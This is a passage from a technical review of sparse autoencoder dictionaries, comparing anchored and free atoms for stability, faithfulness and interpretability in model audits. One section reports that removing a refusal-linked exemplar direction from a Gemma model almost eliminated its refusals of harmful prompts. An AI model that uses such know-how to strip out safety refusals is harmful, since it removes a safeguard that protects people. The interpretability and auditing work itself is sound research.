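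Nelson and colleagues ran those experiments on Pythia-160m and DINOv2, using 4,096 atoms and K = 40. They compared a TopK SAE with three variants, each of which adds one change to the one before:

- *Signed codes* keep the K coefficients that are largest in absolute value, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- *Conditioning* penalizes overlap between atoms that are likely to fire together.
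- A *multistep encoder* refines the code over five rounds instead of computing it in one pass.

The researchers paired the atoms of two runs, then measured how much the sets of active atoms overlap on each input. An overlap of 1 means both runs activate the same atoms.

| Model | SAE | Error | Atom similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | + signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
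| Pythia | + conditioning | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia | + multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | + signed codes | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | + conditioning | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | + multistep encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The TopK SAEs on Pythia learn fairly similar atoms in both runs, but an overlap of 0.398 means that only about 23 of the 40 active atoms are the same. Signed codes raise this to about 31 but increase reconstruction error by 7%. On DINOv2, signed codes barely change the overlap, while conditioning increases it but makes the atoms slightly less similar. The multistep encoder is almost perfectly stable on one of the artificial data sets, but on real activations it is less stable than plain TopK, despite its lower error.

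The results reveal a gap in the evidence for anchoring. Anchoring constrains only the atoms, and the stability scores for archetypal SAEs compare only atoms, so we can't tell from those scores whether two archetypal runs would flag the same transcripts.

Anchoring might even make codes less stable, because overlapping atoms make it harder to tell which of them an activation contains. Nelson and colleagues' overlap measure suggests that atoms likely to fire together in their TopK dictionary for DINOv2 have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.045. The RA-SAE's stable rank of 5.9 implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.17 between its atoms, if they have similar lengths. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and comparing the codes directly would be easy.

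ITDA avoids part of the problem because it computes codes from its dictionary by a fixed rule, so identical dictionaries always give the same codes. But when dictionaries differ, a fixed rule can lower the overlap. When Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to their TopK dictionaries for DINOv2, the overlap fell from 0.52 to 0.32.

### Stability without anchoring

Signed codes and conditioning can make an SAE more stable without tying its atoms to the data. Changing how the SAE enforces sparsity has a larger effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. HierarchicalTopK, in the table, trains one dictionary to work at several values of K.

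| SAE | Active atoms | Explained variance | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable atoms but reconstructs worst, while JumpReLU removes about two thirds of the unstable atoms with only a small loss in reconstruction. The table doesn't include an archetypal SAE because the team couldn't get one to reconstruct text activations competitively. Brzozowski and Chung likewise found a large loss in reconstruction with archetypal SAEs on Pythia.

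Pooling atoms across runs avoids most of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several SAEs, merged near-duplicate atoms and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They initialized a new SAE with these atoms and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable atoms. Its automatic interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but it did slightly worse on two tests that delete atoms to remove specific information (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

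Like an archetypal SAE, the pooled SAE is stable largely because of its starting dictionary. However, the pooled SAE's starting atoms had already recurred in runs with independent random starts, so their recurrence is evidence about the data and the training objective. The main drawback of pooling is that it requires training several SAEs instead of one, although a modest number was enough. Some pooled atoms also drifted toward less reproducible directions during the final training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

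Brzozowski and Chung propose a method that uses less compute in *Aligned Training* (2026). They require the dot product of each atom with its own encoder vector to equal 1, which ties together two parts that an ordinary SAE trains separately. They report a significant gain in stability, measured by nearest neighbours, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. They attribute the gain to the constraint removing the encoder's freedom to rotate away from the atoms, but it removes only part of that freedom. For an atom at (1, 0), encoder vectors at (1, 0) and (1, 5) both satisfy the constraint, though they are 79° apart.

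### Recurrence as evidence

Checking whether atoms recur across training runs can expose a dictionary that only looks meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable atoms collapsed, but automatic explanations of the atoms could still score well, so an auditor who checked only the explanations could have missed the problem.

An atom that fails to recur may still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's atoms responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity with 87% accuracy, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that another would find. When Anthropic found no atom for awareness of a grader, this was only weak evidence that the model lacked such a feature.

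Recurrence also does not prove that an atom represents a single feature, because the same error can occur in every run. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, 470 of the 512 atoms in the smallest dictionary recurred under a new seed, but only 303 had a match in every larger dictionary. At least 167 atoms, about a third, therefore recurred at the smallest size but had no match in at least one larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues interpret many atoms in small dictionaries as mixtures of features. One atom in their 4,096-atom dictionary responds to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers franchise, which have separate atoms in a larger dictionary.

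Two atoms that point in nearly the same direction may have different effects in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether removing each atom of a matched pair has the same effect on the model's output, and reporting the result next to the cosine similarity. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

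## Substitution and intervention tests of faithfulness

An atom that recurs in every training run can still be a poor guide to what the network does. Researchers check this with three kinds of test. In a *substitution test*, they replace activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the network performs. In a *recovery test*, they build artificial activations from known features and count how many of them the dictionary finds. In an *intervention test*, they change an atom's contribution to an activation and observe how the network's behaviour changes. Only the intervention test can show what an individual atom does inside a real network, and an auditor needs to know this before attributing a behaviour to that atom.

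### Replacing activations with reconstructions

A substitution test on a language model uses its *cross-entropy loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. Leask and colleagues convert the loss into a score:

$$\text{loss score} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when it runs on reconstructions, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score is (3.4 − 11)/(3 − 11) = 0.95, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

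The score depends only on the reconstructions, so it can't show whether individual atoms are right. In the earlier example of two triangles in a plane, both sets of atoms rebuild every point exactly, so they would get the same score even though no atom in one matches an atom in the other. The test can still provide evidence against anchoring, because a low score may mean the constraint keeps the dictionary from capturing information the network uses. But a high score gives no reason to prefer anchored atoms to free ones that score equally well.

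Leask and colleagues ran this test on ITDA, whose atoms are stored activations, using two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. The paper reports the scores only in a plot, without exact figures.

Several differences between the methods could explain the result on Gemma:

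- **Training data.** ITDA trained on far fewer tokens than the SAEs. But it had already reached its best performance, so more data alone would probably not close the gap.
- **Dictionary size.** To compare dictionaries of equal size, Leask and colleagues cropped ITDA's dictionary, which discards atoms that its own rule had called for. They suggest that a larger ITDA could match an SAE's reconstruction and would still be cheap to train.
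- **Mixed atoms.** A stored activation contains every feature that was active on its token. If Gemma's activations combine more features than Pythia's, each stored activation is a worse match for any one of them.
- **Coding.** ITDA has no offset, so it must use some of its atoms to rebuild the mean activation. Plain matching pursuit also never revises a coefficient after choosing other atoms, which matters more when atoms overlap.

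Better coding may not help much. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a more careful method of computing codes only very slightly reduced the part of an SAE's error that a linear function can't predict. That result is for SAE atoms, though, which probably overlap less than stored activations do. One could separate the effects of atoms and coding by running matching pursuit on an SAE's atoms and training an SAE encoder for ITDA's atoms.

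Until somebody does this, the Gemma result is evidence against ITDA as a whole, not against anchoring in general. It is even weaker evidence against archetypal SAEs, whose atoms can average out the incidental features of single activations. Leask and colleagues also left out two benchmark tests that intervene on atoms, because those tests rely on assumptions about an SAE's decoder that ITDA doesn't satisfy. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ITDA's atoms have the effects their labels suggest.

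### Recovering known features

With artificial data, researchers can compare atoms directly with the true features. In the recovery test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four SAE types missed more than 90% of the true features despite reconstructing activations well. Each artificial activation combined about 20 of the 3,200 features. The most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. The SAEs found almost exclusively the common ones.

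Even in an easier version of the experiment, where all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE had atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features, though it explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK SAE found nearly all the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on active atoms, which leaves less room for other solutions. So changing the sparsity rule can make a free dictionary succeed or fail, without any anchoring.

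They didn't test anchored dictionaries, but we can estimate how well these would work. In the easier version, each feature is active with probability 0.00625, so only about one activation in 26 million contains exactly one feature, and a method that stores single activations would almost never find one. By the earlier formula, an activation with 20 active features has a cosine of only about 0.22 with each of them.

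The mean of all activations that contain a given feature matches that feature much better, with a cosine of about 0.94. If the data are centred and there are enough of them, the mean points exactly along the feature, because the other features are independent of it and cancel out. The convex hull constraint would therefore exclude almost nothing useful, and an archetypal SAE could in principle pass the test.

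But the test is too favorable to anchoring, because every feature occurs independently of the others, and the main threat to an anchored dictionary is features that always occur together. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have correlated features, and they also ran the same four types of free SAE on a benchmark with more structured correlations. With 20 active atoms, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. Running an archetypal SAE on the same benchmark would show how much anchoring helps or hurts when features are correlated.

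### Dictionaries held near random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much the usual benchmarks reveal about whether an SAE has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of the model fixed at random values:

- A *frozen decoder* has random atoms that never change, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each atom move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
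- A *frozen encoder* has random encoder directions, while the atoms and the activation thresholds learn.

Their main result is that these baselines nearly match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for *sparse probing* (predicting a concept, such as a text's topic, from a single atom's coefficient) and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. However, the baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one. The table gives their results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12, with about 160 active atoms.

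| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform random atoms | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random atoms shaped like the data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing benchmark, RAVEL, is an intervention test. A researcher encodes the token "Paris", replaces some of its coefficients with those from "Tokyo", and feeds the result back to the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

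By that definition, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact but never change the target. Above this baseline, a fully frozen decoder gains only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so the benchmark can hardly separate good dictionaries from bad ones there.

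The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at editing, but its atoms aren't purely random. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows it to turn by up to 37°. An atom that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at (0, 1). In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a turn of up to 18°, the editing score fell only to 0.68, still far above the frozen decoder's. Even a small learned component seems to be enough for most of the effect.

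Atoms held near random vectors can also do well, so a good probing or editing score for an RA-SAE would not by itself show that atoms near the data are more faithful. The score might instead come from the encoder and the small movements that training allows. To show that nearness to data matters, an experiment needs a control whose atoms stay equally close to something else. For example, one could replace the centroids of an RA-SAE with random vectors and leave everything else the same.

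The two frozen decoders in the table come close to such a control. One has atoms drawn uniformly from all directions, and the other has random atoms that match the covariance of real activations, so they point more often in directions where the data vary most. Matching the covariance raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57, but the editing score barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. The matched atoms resemble the data only in overall shape and aren't averages of real activations, but the comparison still shows that making atoms more like the data can improve reconstruction without improving interventions.

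### Steering with groups of neurons

Free atoms can also work well in interventions. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to feedforward-layer activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. Each activation records how strongly every neuron in the layer fires on one token. Semi-NMF leaves atoms free and keeps codes nonnegative. They learned 100 to 400 atoms per layer and kept only the largest entries of each, so that an atom describes a small group of neurons that fire together.

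The first test measured concept detection. A language model read the texts that most strongly activated an atom and described the concept they shared. It then wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the atoms responded more strongly to the sentences about their concept. The semi-NMF atoms did about as well as large public SAEs trained on the layers' outputs, and better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of atoms.

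*Steering* is a stronger test of faithfulness. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one atom and generated text. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight texts for each, and kept the best setting. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and the final score combined the two. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested. It often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept.

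The advantage is relative, because no method steered reliably. In a separate comparison on Llama, semi-NMF's average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. The comparison with public SAEs also uses 100 semi-NMF atoms but only a random sample from the SAEs' much larger dictionaries. A small dictionary tends to capture common, broad concepts, which may be easier to express after a neutral prompt. The SAEs of matching size remove this difference, but 100 atoms is far fewer than SAEs were designed to have.

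Shafran and colleagues emphasize that their atoms are easy to trace to the data, since the codes record how much each atom contributes to each token. But this doesn't keep the atoms near the data. For fixed codes, the best semi-NMF atom is a combination of activations whose weights can be negative, and dropping its small entries can move it even farther from the data. For example, if the activations are (4, 1) and (1, 4), keeping only the largest entry of an atom at (4, 1) gives (4, 0), which is outside the wedge between the two activations.

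The atoms are also combinations of the model's own neurons. A feedforward layer normally has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so combinations of neurons can usually produce any output direction, and building atoms from them doesn't confine the atoms to a region either. The atoms are tied to the model's mechanism because each one uses only a small number of neurons.

Starting from k-means clusters didn't improve the atoms' causal effects. At layer 23 of Llama, the steering score was 0.47 with a k-means start and 0.45 with a random one. At layer 16, the scores were 0.28 and 0.31, respectively. Both differences are small compared with the spread between atoms. The k-means start did cut the average number of training iterations by more than half.

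The study didn't include convex NMF, which differs from semi-NMF only in anchoring its atoms. Comparing the two methods on the same neurons, with small entries kept, would test the constraint without the complications of an SAE's encoder.

### When interventions leave the data

Fel and colleagues worry that a direction far from real activations may fail to engage any mechanism in the network. Such a direction can also mislead by engaging a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use, an illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023.

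For example, suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate is always 0, but changing it would strongly affect later layers. To test the direction (1, 1), a researcher takes the activation of a negative review, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along (1, 1) with that of a positive review, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has changed. The network therefore appears to use the direction (1, 1) for sentiment, even though neither coordinate carries sentiment to the output in normal use.

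Anchoring prevents the illusion in this example. Every weighted average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has a second coordinate of 0, so no anchored atom can point along (1, 1). But the advantage is small, because if a free atom fires, reconstruction training also removes any component of it that never occurs in the data.

The protection disappears if the second coordinate varies even slightly. If the activations are the four points (±1, ±0.1), their convex hull contains (0.1, 0.1), which points along (1, 1). Scaling this atom up tenfold recovers the misleading direction. When the data lie to one side of the origin, the hull may still exclude such a direction, but it can exclude real features for the same reason.

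Off-data interventions can also be informative. Shafran and colleagues found that the semi-NMF atoms for the seven days of the week share a core group of neurons, and that each day also has some neurons of its own. They amplified these groups separately in GPT-2 large. Amplifying the core group raised the next-word scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score and lowered nearly all the others. For example, amplifying Sunday's neurons raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered those of the other six days by 0.4 to 2.0.

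In ordinary text, a mention of Sunday presumably activates both the core neurons and Sunday's own neurons, so activating only Sunday's own is unusual for the network. Doing so still had a specific effect that makes sense. An uncentred anchored atom for Sunday would also include the core, so adding it would probably promote every day of the week.

An edited activation can also land far from the data even when the atom is close to it. Suppose the data have four clusters, with centroids at (4, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2), as in the earlier example about a shared mean. Their convex hull is a small diamond around (3, 3). Adding the anchored atom (4, 3) to the activation (2, 3) gives (6, 6), far outside the diamond, because the sum contains the mean twice. Removing the atom's direction from the activation (3, 4) gives (−0.84, 1.12), which is also outside.

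Centring helps, but only at moderate strengths. The centred atom is (1, 0). Adding it to (2, 3) once gives (3, 3), which is inside the diamond, and adding it twice gives (4, 3), which is one of the centroids. Adding it three times gives (5, 3), which is outside. Adding a large enough multiple of any atom has the same result, because the convex hull of finitely many points is bounded.

In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) tested interventions with atoms taken from real activations. Her method sorts activations into regions, each built around a stored activation called an *exemplar*. A new activation joins an exemplar's region if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes an exemplar itself. Like ITDA, the method needs no gradient descent, but it decides what to store by distance, while ITDA uses reconstruction error.

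An accompanying post, *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning*, describes a test on an instruction-tuned Gemma model that refuses harmful requests. One region contained most of the prompts that the model refused. In the best run, removing the direction of that region's exemplar almost eliminated refusals of other harmful prompts. Adding the same direction was much less successful. It had no visible effect at low strength. Past a threshold, the model began to open with apologies but did not refuse coherently, and at higher strengths the text broke down into repetition. So adding an atom that comes from a real activation can still stop the model from writing normal text.

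The post interprets the direction as necessary but not sufficient for refusal. It notes that adding a refusal direction from earlier work does produce coherent refusals. That earlier direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the different result may reflect an advantage of averages over single activations. An exemplar also carries information about whatever else was in its prompt.

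The exemplars may be more useful for detecting interventions that push activations too far from real data. Once the dictionary is complete, every typical activation should be close to some exemplar. In a dictionary built on the Pile, activations from random tokens were farther from their nearest exemplar than activations from ordinary text, with Bulgarian Wikipedia in between. The difference was smaller in later layers. A researcher could measure this distance before and after an edit and treat the results with caution if it rises sharply. The check works for both free and anchored atoms, and it examines the edited activation, which is what the network receives.

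A researcher can also move an activation part of the way toward an anchored atom instead of adding the atom to it. For example, the point halfway between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3.5, 3.5), which is still in the diamond. If both points start in the convex hull, the result stays there, but the move weakens every other feature of the original activation. The result can also be outside the region where activations occur, even though it is in the hull. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between activations quickly leave that region.

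### The missing causal comparison

The available experiments don't test whether anchoring makes interventions more faithful. The ITDA study compares anchored and free dictionaries but doesn't intervene on atoms. Korznikov and colleagues intervene on free and random atoms, and Shafran and colleagues intervene on free ones. Rumbelow intervenes on real activations, but the refusal test has no matching dictionary of free atoms for comparison. The plausibility benchmark measures whether atoms align with a classifier's weights, without changing any activation.

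Much of the equipment for a better test already exists. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2025) describes a public set of SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with seven types of SAE, three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity, all trained with standardized settings. None of the seven types is anchored. Adding an RA-SAE would allow a comparison on the same layers, but several details would need care:

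- **Starting point.** Both dictionaries should start from the same centroids, since a shared start alone can change the result.
- **Sparsity and reconstruction.** Brzozowski and Chung's archetypal SAE reconstructed Pythia's activations worse than a free one with the same K. If a worse reconstruction replaces the activation during an edit, the lost information can look like an effect of the atom. Researchers can avoid this by adding the original reconstruction error back after each edit.
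- **Strength of the edit.** Atoms of different lengths have different effects at the same coefficient. Shafran and colleagues instead chose strengths that changed the model's output distribution by set amounts, and the same approach would work here.
- **Shared mean.** On uncentred data, an anchored atom also adds part of the mean activation. The experiment should include a version with the mean removed.
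- **Random control.** A third dictionary should have atoms held equally close to random vectors, to show whether closeness to data makes the difference.

The researcher would then pair atoms that respond to the same concept and delete or amplify each one on new inputs. Doing this to the more faithful atom should change the behaviour its label predicts without affecting other behaviour. The inputs should include pairs of concepts that nearly always occur together, because an anchored atom is most likely to change both at once in those cases.

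## Human interpretability and use in model audits

An anchored atom comes with source examples, the texts or image patches whose activations were used to construct it. These might help an auditor even if the atom is no more stable or faithful than a free one. But researchers can interpret any atom by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, so source examples are useful only if they provide information that those inputs don't.

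### From one source to thousands

A single text and a position in it completely specify an ITDA atom, so anyone with the model can run the text and recompute the atom. Sometimes the source also makes a code easy to read. For example, Leask and colleagues decompose the activation of the token "question" in a sentence about a website that hosts questionnaires. The two atoms with the largest coefficients (3.98 and 2.06) come from a newsletter and a medical article, both in passages containing the word "questions". The third (1.56) comes from an XML header, which doesn't help explain the activation.

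A source is only one example, though, and it can suggest a tidier meaning than the atom has. The atom from the homework advertisement supposedly responds to offers of help. Leask and colleagues list five randomly sampled texts on which its coefficient is above 2. Four are about help or support, and the fifth is a note about software libraries. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, so a source example alone can't earn a label a higher rating. The support is moderate if the label predicts when the atom fires on new inputs, and stronger if the label also holds for near misses chosen to make it fail.

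The original archetypal experiments used 250 million activations and 32,000 clusters, so each centroid summarized about 7,800 activations on average. A reader can look at the patches nearest a centroid and ask what they share, which is easier than guessing which part of a single text matters.

An archetypal atom can mix many centroids, and then it may have no particular example to point to. If it gives equal weight to 100 average clusters, about 780,000 activations lie behind it, and each contributes about one part in 780,000. A simple measure of this spread is the effective number of centroids,

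$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

where the $w_j$ are the atom's weights. It is 1.2 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 100 for the even mixture. Publishing this number with each atom would tell readers whether its sources are worth looking up.

Even a short list of sources can mislead, because the weights aren't unique. Suppose k-means finds white dogs at (1, 1), black dogs at (3, 1), white cats at (1, 3) and black cats at (3, 3). An atom at (2, 2) is an equal mix of white dogs and black cats, of black dogs and white cats, or of all four groups. The reconstruction loss depends only on the atom's position, so it is the same for all of these mixes. With 32,000 centroids in 768 dimensions, every atom in the interior of the hull can be produced by infinitely many sets of weights. An RA-SAE atom also includes a displacement that has no source.

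Instead of using the recipe, a reader can look up the real activations closest to the atom. On DINOv2, a typical RA-SAE atom closely resembles a real image patch, unlike a typical TopK atom. This is probably the best argument that anchoring helps readers. The argument is weaker if the activations share a large mean, which makes everything look similar, and Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong link between closeness to data and interpretability among free dictionaries.

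### Evidence that people can read the atoms

Leask and colleagues tested ITDA with an automated interpretability benchmark. They plot the scores but don't report the numbers. In the introduction they call ITDA comparable to SAEs, but in the discussion they say it does worse on interpretability tasks than recent SAEs such as TopK, though often about as well as ReLU SAEs. The second description is more specific, and it gives no evidence that stored activations are easier to interpret.

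In the benchmark used to score ITDA's interpretability, a language model describes each atom from texts that activate it. The scores warrant strong caution, and random baselines can also score well on such tests. The benchmark also doesn't test ITDA's main claimed advantage, because it doesn't measure how much a reader could predict from an atom's source text alone. Repeating the test with only the source text given to the model would measure that directly.

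The evidence on archetypal SAEs consists mainly of selected examples. Fel and colleagues show three of the 16,000 atoms that an RA-SAE learned from DINOv2. One fires on the shadows of dogs, one on barbers but not their clients, and one on the edges of petals. They also compare the RA-SAE's five most important atoms for the rabbit class with those of a TopK SAE. The RA-SAE has separate atoms for ears, face, body and paws, whereas the TopK SAE's atoms are less specific.

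These pictures show that some archetypal atoms look meaningful, but not how many do or whether a free dictionary of the same size has fewer, since the comparison covers one class out of a thousand. The labels also need harder tests. If the barber atom represents barbers, it should not activate on a client holding scissors or a surgeon bending over a patient, and it should perhaps activate on a barber with no client in the chair.

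Studies with human raters are scarce, and none seems to compare anchored atoms with free ones. A small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues covered two atoms of a free dictionary. Most people recognized the concepts, "branches" and "water", but found it harder to predict the atoms' activity on new images. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, while a language model working from captions scored 0.66 and 0.88.

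The same study suggests that other design choices can matter a great deal. Among SAEs with free atoms, the automated interpretability score, averaged over nine combinations of model and image collection, was 0.35 for those with a matching-pursuit encoder, 0.26 for vanilla SAEs and 0.08 for TopK SAEs. The matching-pursuit SAEs used less than 1% of their atoms on each patch and the TopK SAEs about 20%, which may explain much of the gap between their scores.

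*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) uses human judgement without requiring a new survey for every dictionary. Its method matches groups of atoms to concepts that people have already annotated in images, then changes one attribute of an image and checks whether the matched atoms respond as expected. On CLIP and DINOv2, enlarging the dictionary could reduce this agreement. Testing an RA-SAE and a free SAE of the same size this way would provide much better evidence than a gallery of chosen atoms.

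### Anchoring atoms to words

Language models offer another set of reference points, their own vocabulary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, train a TopK SAE whose atoms are drawn toward *token embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The method minimizes

$$\text{reconstruction error} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{v}\, \cos(d_i, w_v),$$

where $d_i$ is one of $m$ atoms, $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. After training, each atom takes the name of its nearest token. The result isn't an anchored dictionary in the usual sense, because the reference points aren't activations from the layer under study and the atoms may end up anywhere.

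Naming the atoms had almost no effect on reconstruction. VASAE and a standard SAE both explained 96.5% of the variance on GPT-2 small and 93.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2, between 89% and 94% of VASAE's atoms had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token embedding, whereas none of the standard SAE's atoms did. VASAE's share fell to 68.5% in the last layer. On Llama, with a stronger pull, it was 92.8% in the first layer, lower in the middle and unstable in the last. This pattern makes sense if later layers represent more about context and less about individual words.

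The high shares may exaggerate how many useful atoms have a name, because they include every atom, even any that never fire. An atom that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the second term alone would pull it to a token. The GPT-2 dictionary has 50,257 atoms and uses only 32 at a time, so many could never fire.

Another result suggests the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues fixed every atom at a token embedding, explained variance on GPT-2 fell to −0.43, worse than always returning the mean. Yet VASAE, with about nine tenths of its atoms close to tokens, reconstructs as well as an unconstrained dictionary. The remaining tenth may account for most of that reconstruction. This is only a suspicion, because the fixed dictionary was also handicapped by having no offset and being unable to change the lengths of its atoms. Reporting what share of the frequently firing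 atoms are close to tokens would settle it.

The paper's examples show only atoms that are already close to a token, so they can't settle the question. For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, the atom names in GPT-2's early and middle layers include "located", "Street" and "corner". These fit the sentence, but a single token couldn't express a concept like "barber but not client". Names also repeat, since roughly 46,000 aligned atoms in a GPT-2 layer share about 27,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe a name as a starting point for inspection and say that explaining an atom requires further evidence about what it does.

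### The DINOv2 concept atlas

The largest practical use of an anchored dictionary so far appears to be the public atlas of DINOv2 concepts in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Fel and colleagues used their 32,000-atom archetypal dictionary to find which atoms matter for classifying images, outlining objects (segmentation) and estimating depth.

For each task they used a *linear probe*, a simple predictor that multiplies an activation by a weight vector $w$. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction splits the prediction into one part per atom:

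$$w \cdot x \;\approx\; \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j).$$

The importance of atom $j$ is its average coefficient times $w \cdot d_j$. For example, an atom with an average coefficient of 0.2 and a dot product of 3 adds 0.6 to the average prediction.

Classification drew on the widest range of atoms. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important was an atom the team calls "Elsewhere". It fires across the image except on the animal, but stops firing when the animal is removed. The atom therefore depends on the animal, but a heatmap would highlight the background and suggest that the model relies on that instead.

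Source examples would probably mislead a reader here too. If the atom's centroids come from the patches where it fires, they would show grass or carpet, with no sign of the nearby rabbit. The team found the dependence by masking parts of the image and watching the atom's response, a method that works just as well for a free atom.

The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all fire along object borders. For depth, the team altered images to remove or keep particular cues, for instance by blurring away shadows, and recorded how 100 important atoms responded. They found three families of atoms, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows and to sudden changes in texture, although some atoms were mixed.

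The atlas also revealed atoms that nobody was looking for. Hundreds fire only on DINOv2's *register tokens*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Several of these respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. Three other atoms fire throughout the data set and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image.

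An anchored dictionary can support a large and productive study. Whether anchoring contributed to the findings is unknown, because the team didn't repeat the analysis with a free dictionary of the same size. They chose the archetypal SAE for its reported stability. Their own Minkowski hypothesis gives reason to doubt that single directions are the right units for such an atlas.

### Rare behaviour

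An auditor has to find behaviour that the model shows only occasionally, and clustering can hide it. Suppose 50 of the 250 million tokens involve an unusual behaviour, and k-means puts them all in one cluster of average size, about 7,800 tokens. They make up 0.6% of the cluster, so if their activations differ from the others by a vector $u$, they move the centroid by only $0.006u$. The atlas has 128,000 smaller clusters, averaging about 2,900 tokens if each image was used once, but 50 tokens would still make up less than 2% of one.

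k-means could give the 50 tokens their own centroid, but only if that reduced the total squared error more than splitting an ordinary cluster would. An ordinary cluster has about 156 times as many tokens, so the unusual ones would have to lie very far from everything else. On centred data, an atom could still point along $u$ by mixing other centroids. The auditor would then have an atom for the behaviour, but none of its source clusters would show it.

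A free SAE has no centroids to blur, but its training does little to make it learn the behaviour, because fifty tokens make up 0.00002% of the training data and an atom for them barely lowers the average error. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that sampling more of the relevant data, or giving poorly handled cases more weight in training, improves access to rare concepts. Both remedies work directly on a free SAE, while an anchored SAE would also need new centroids.

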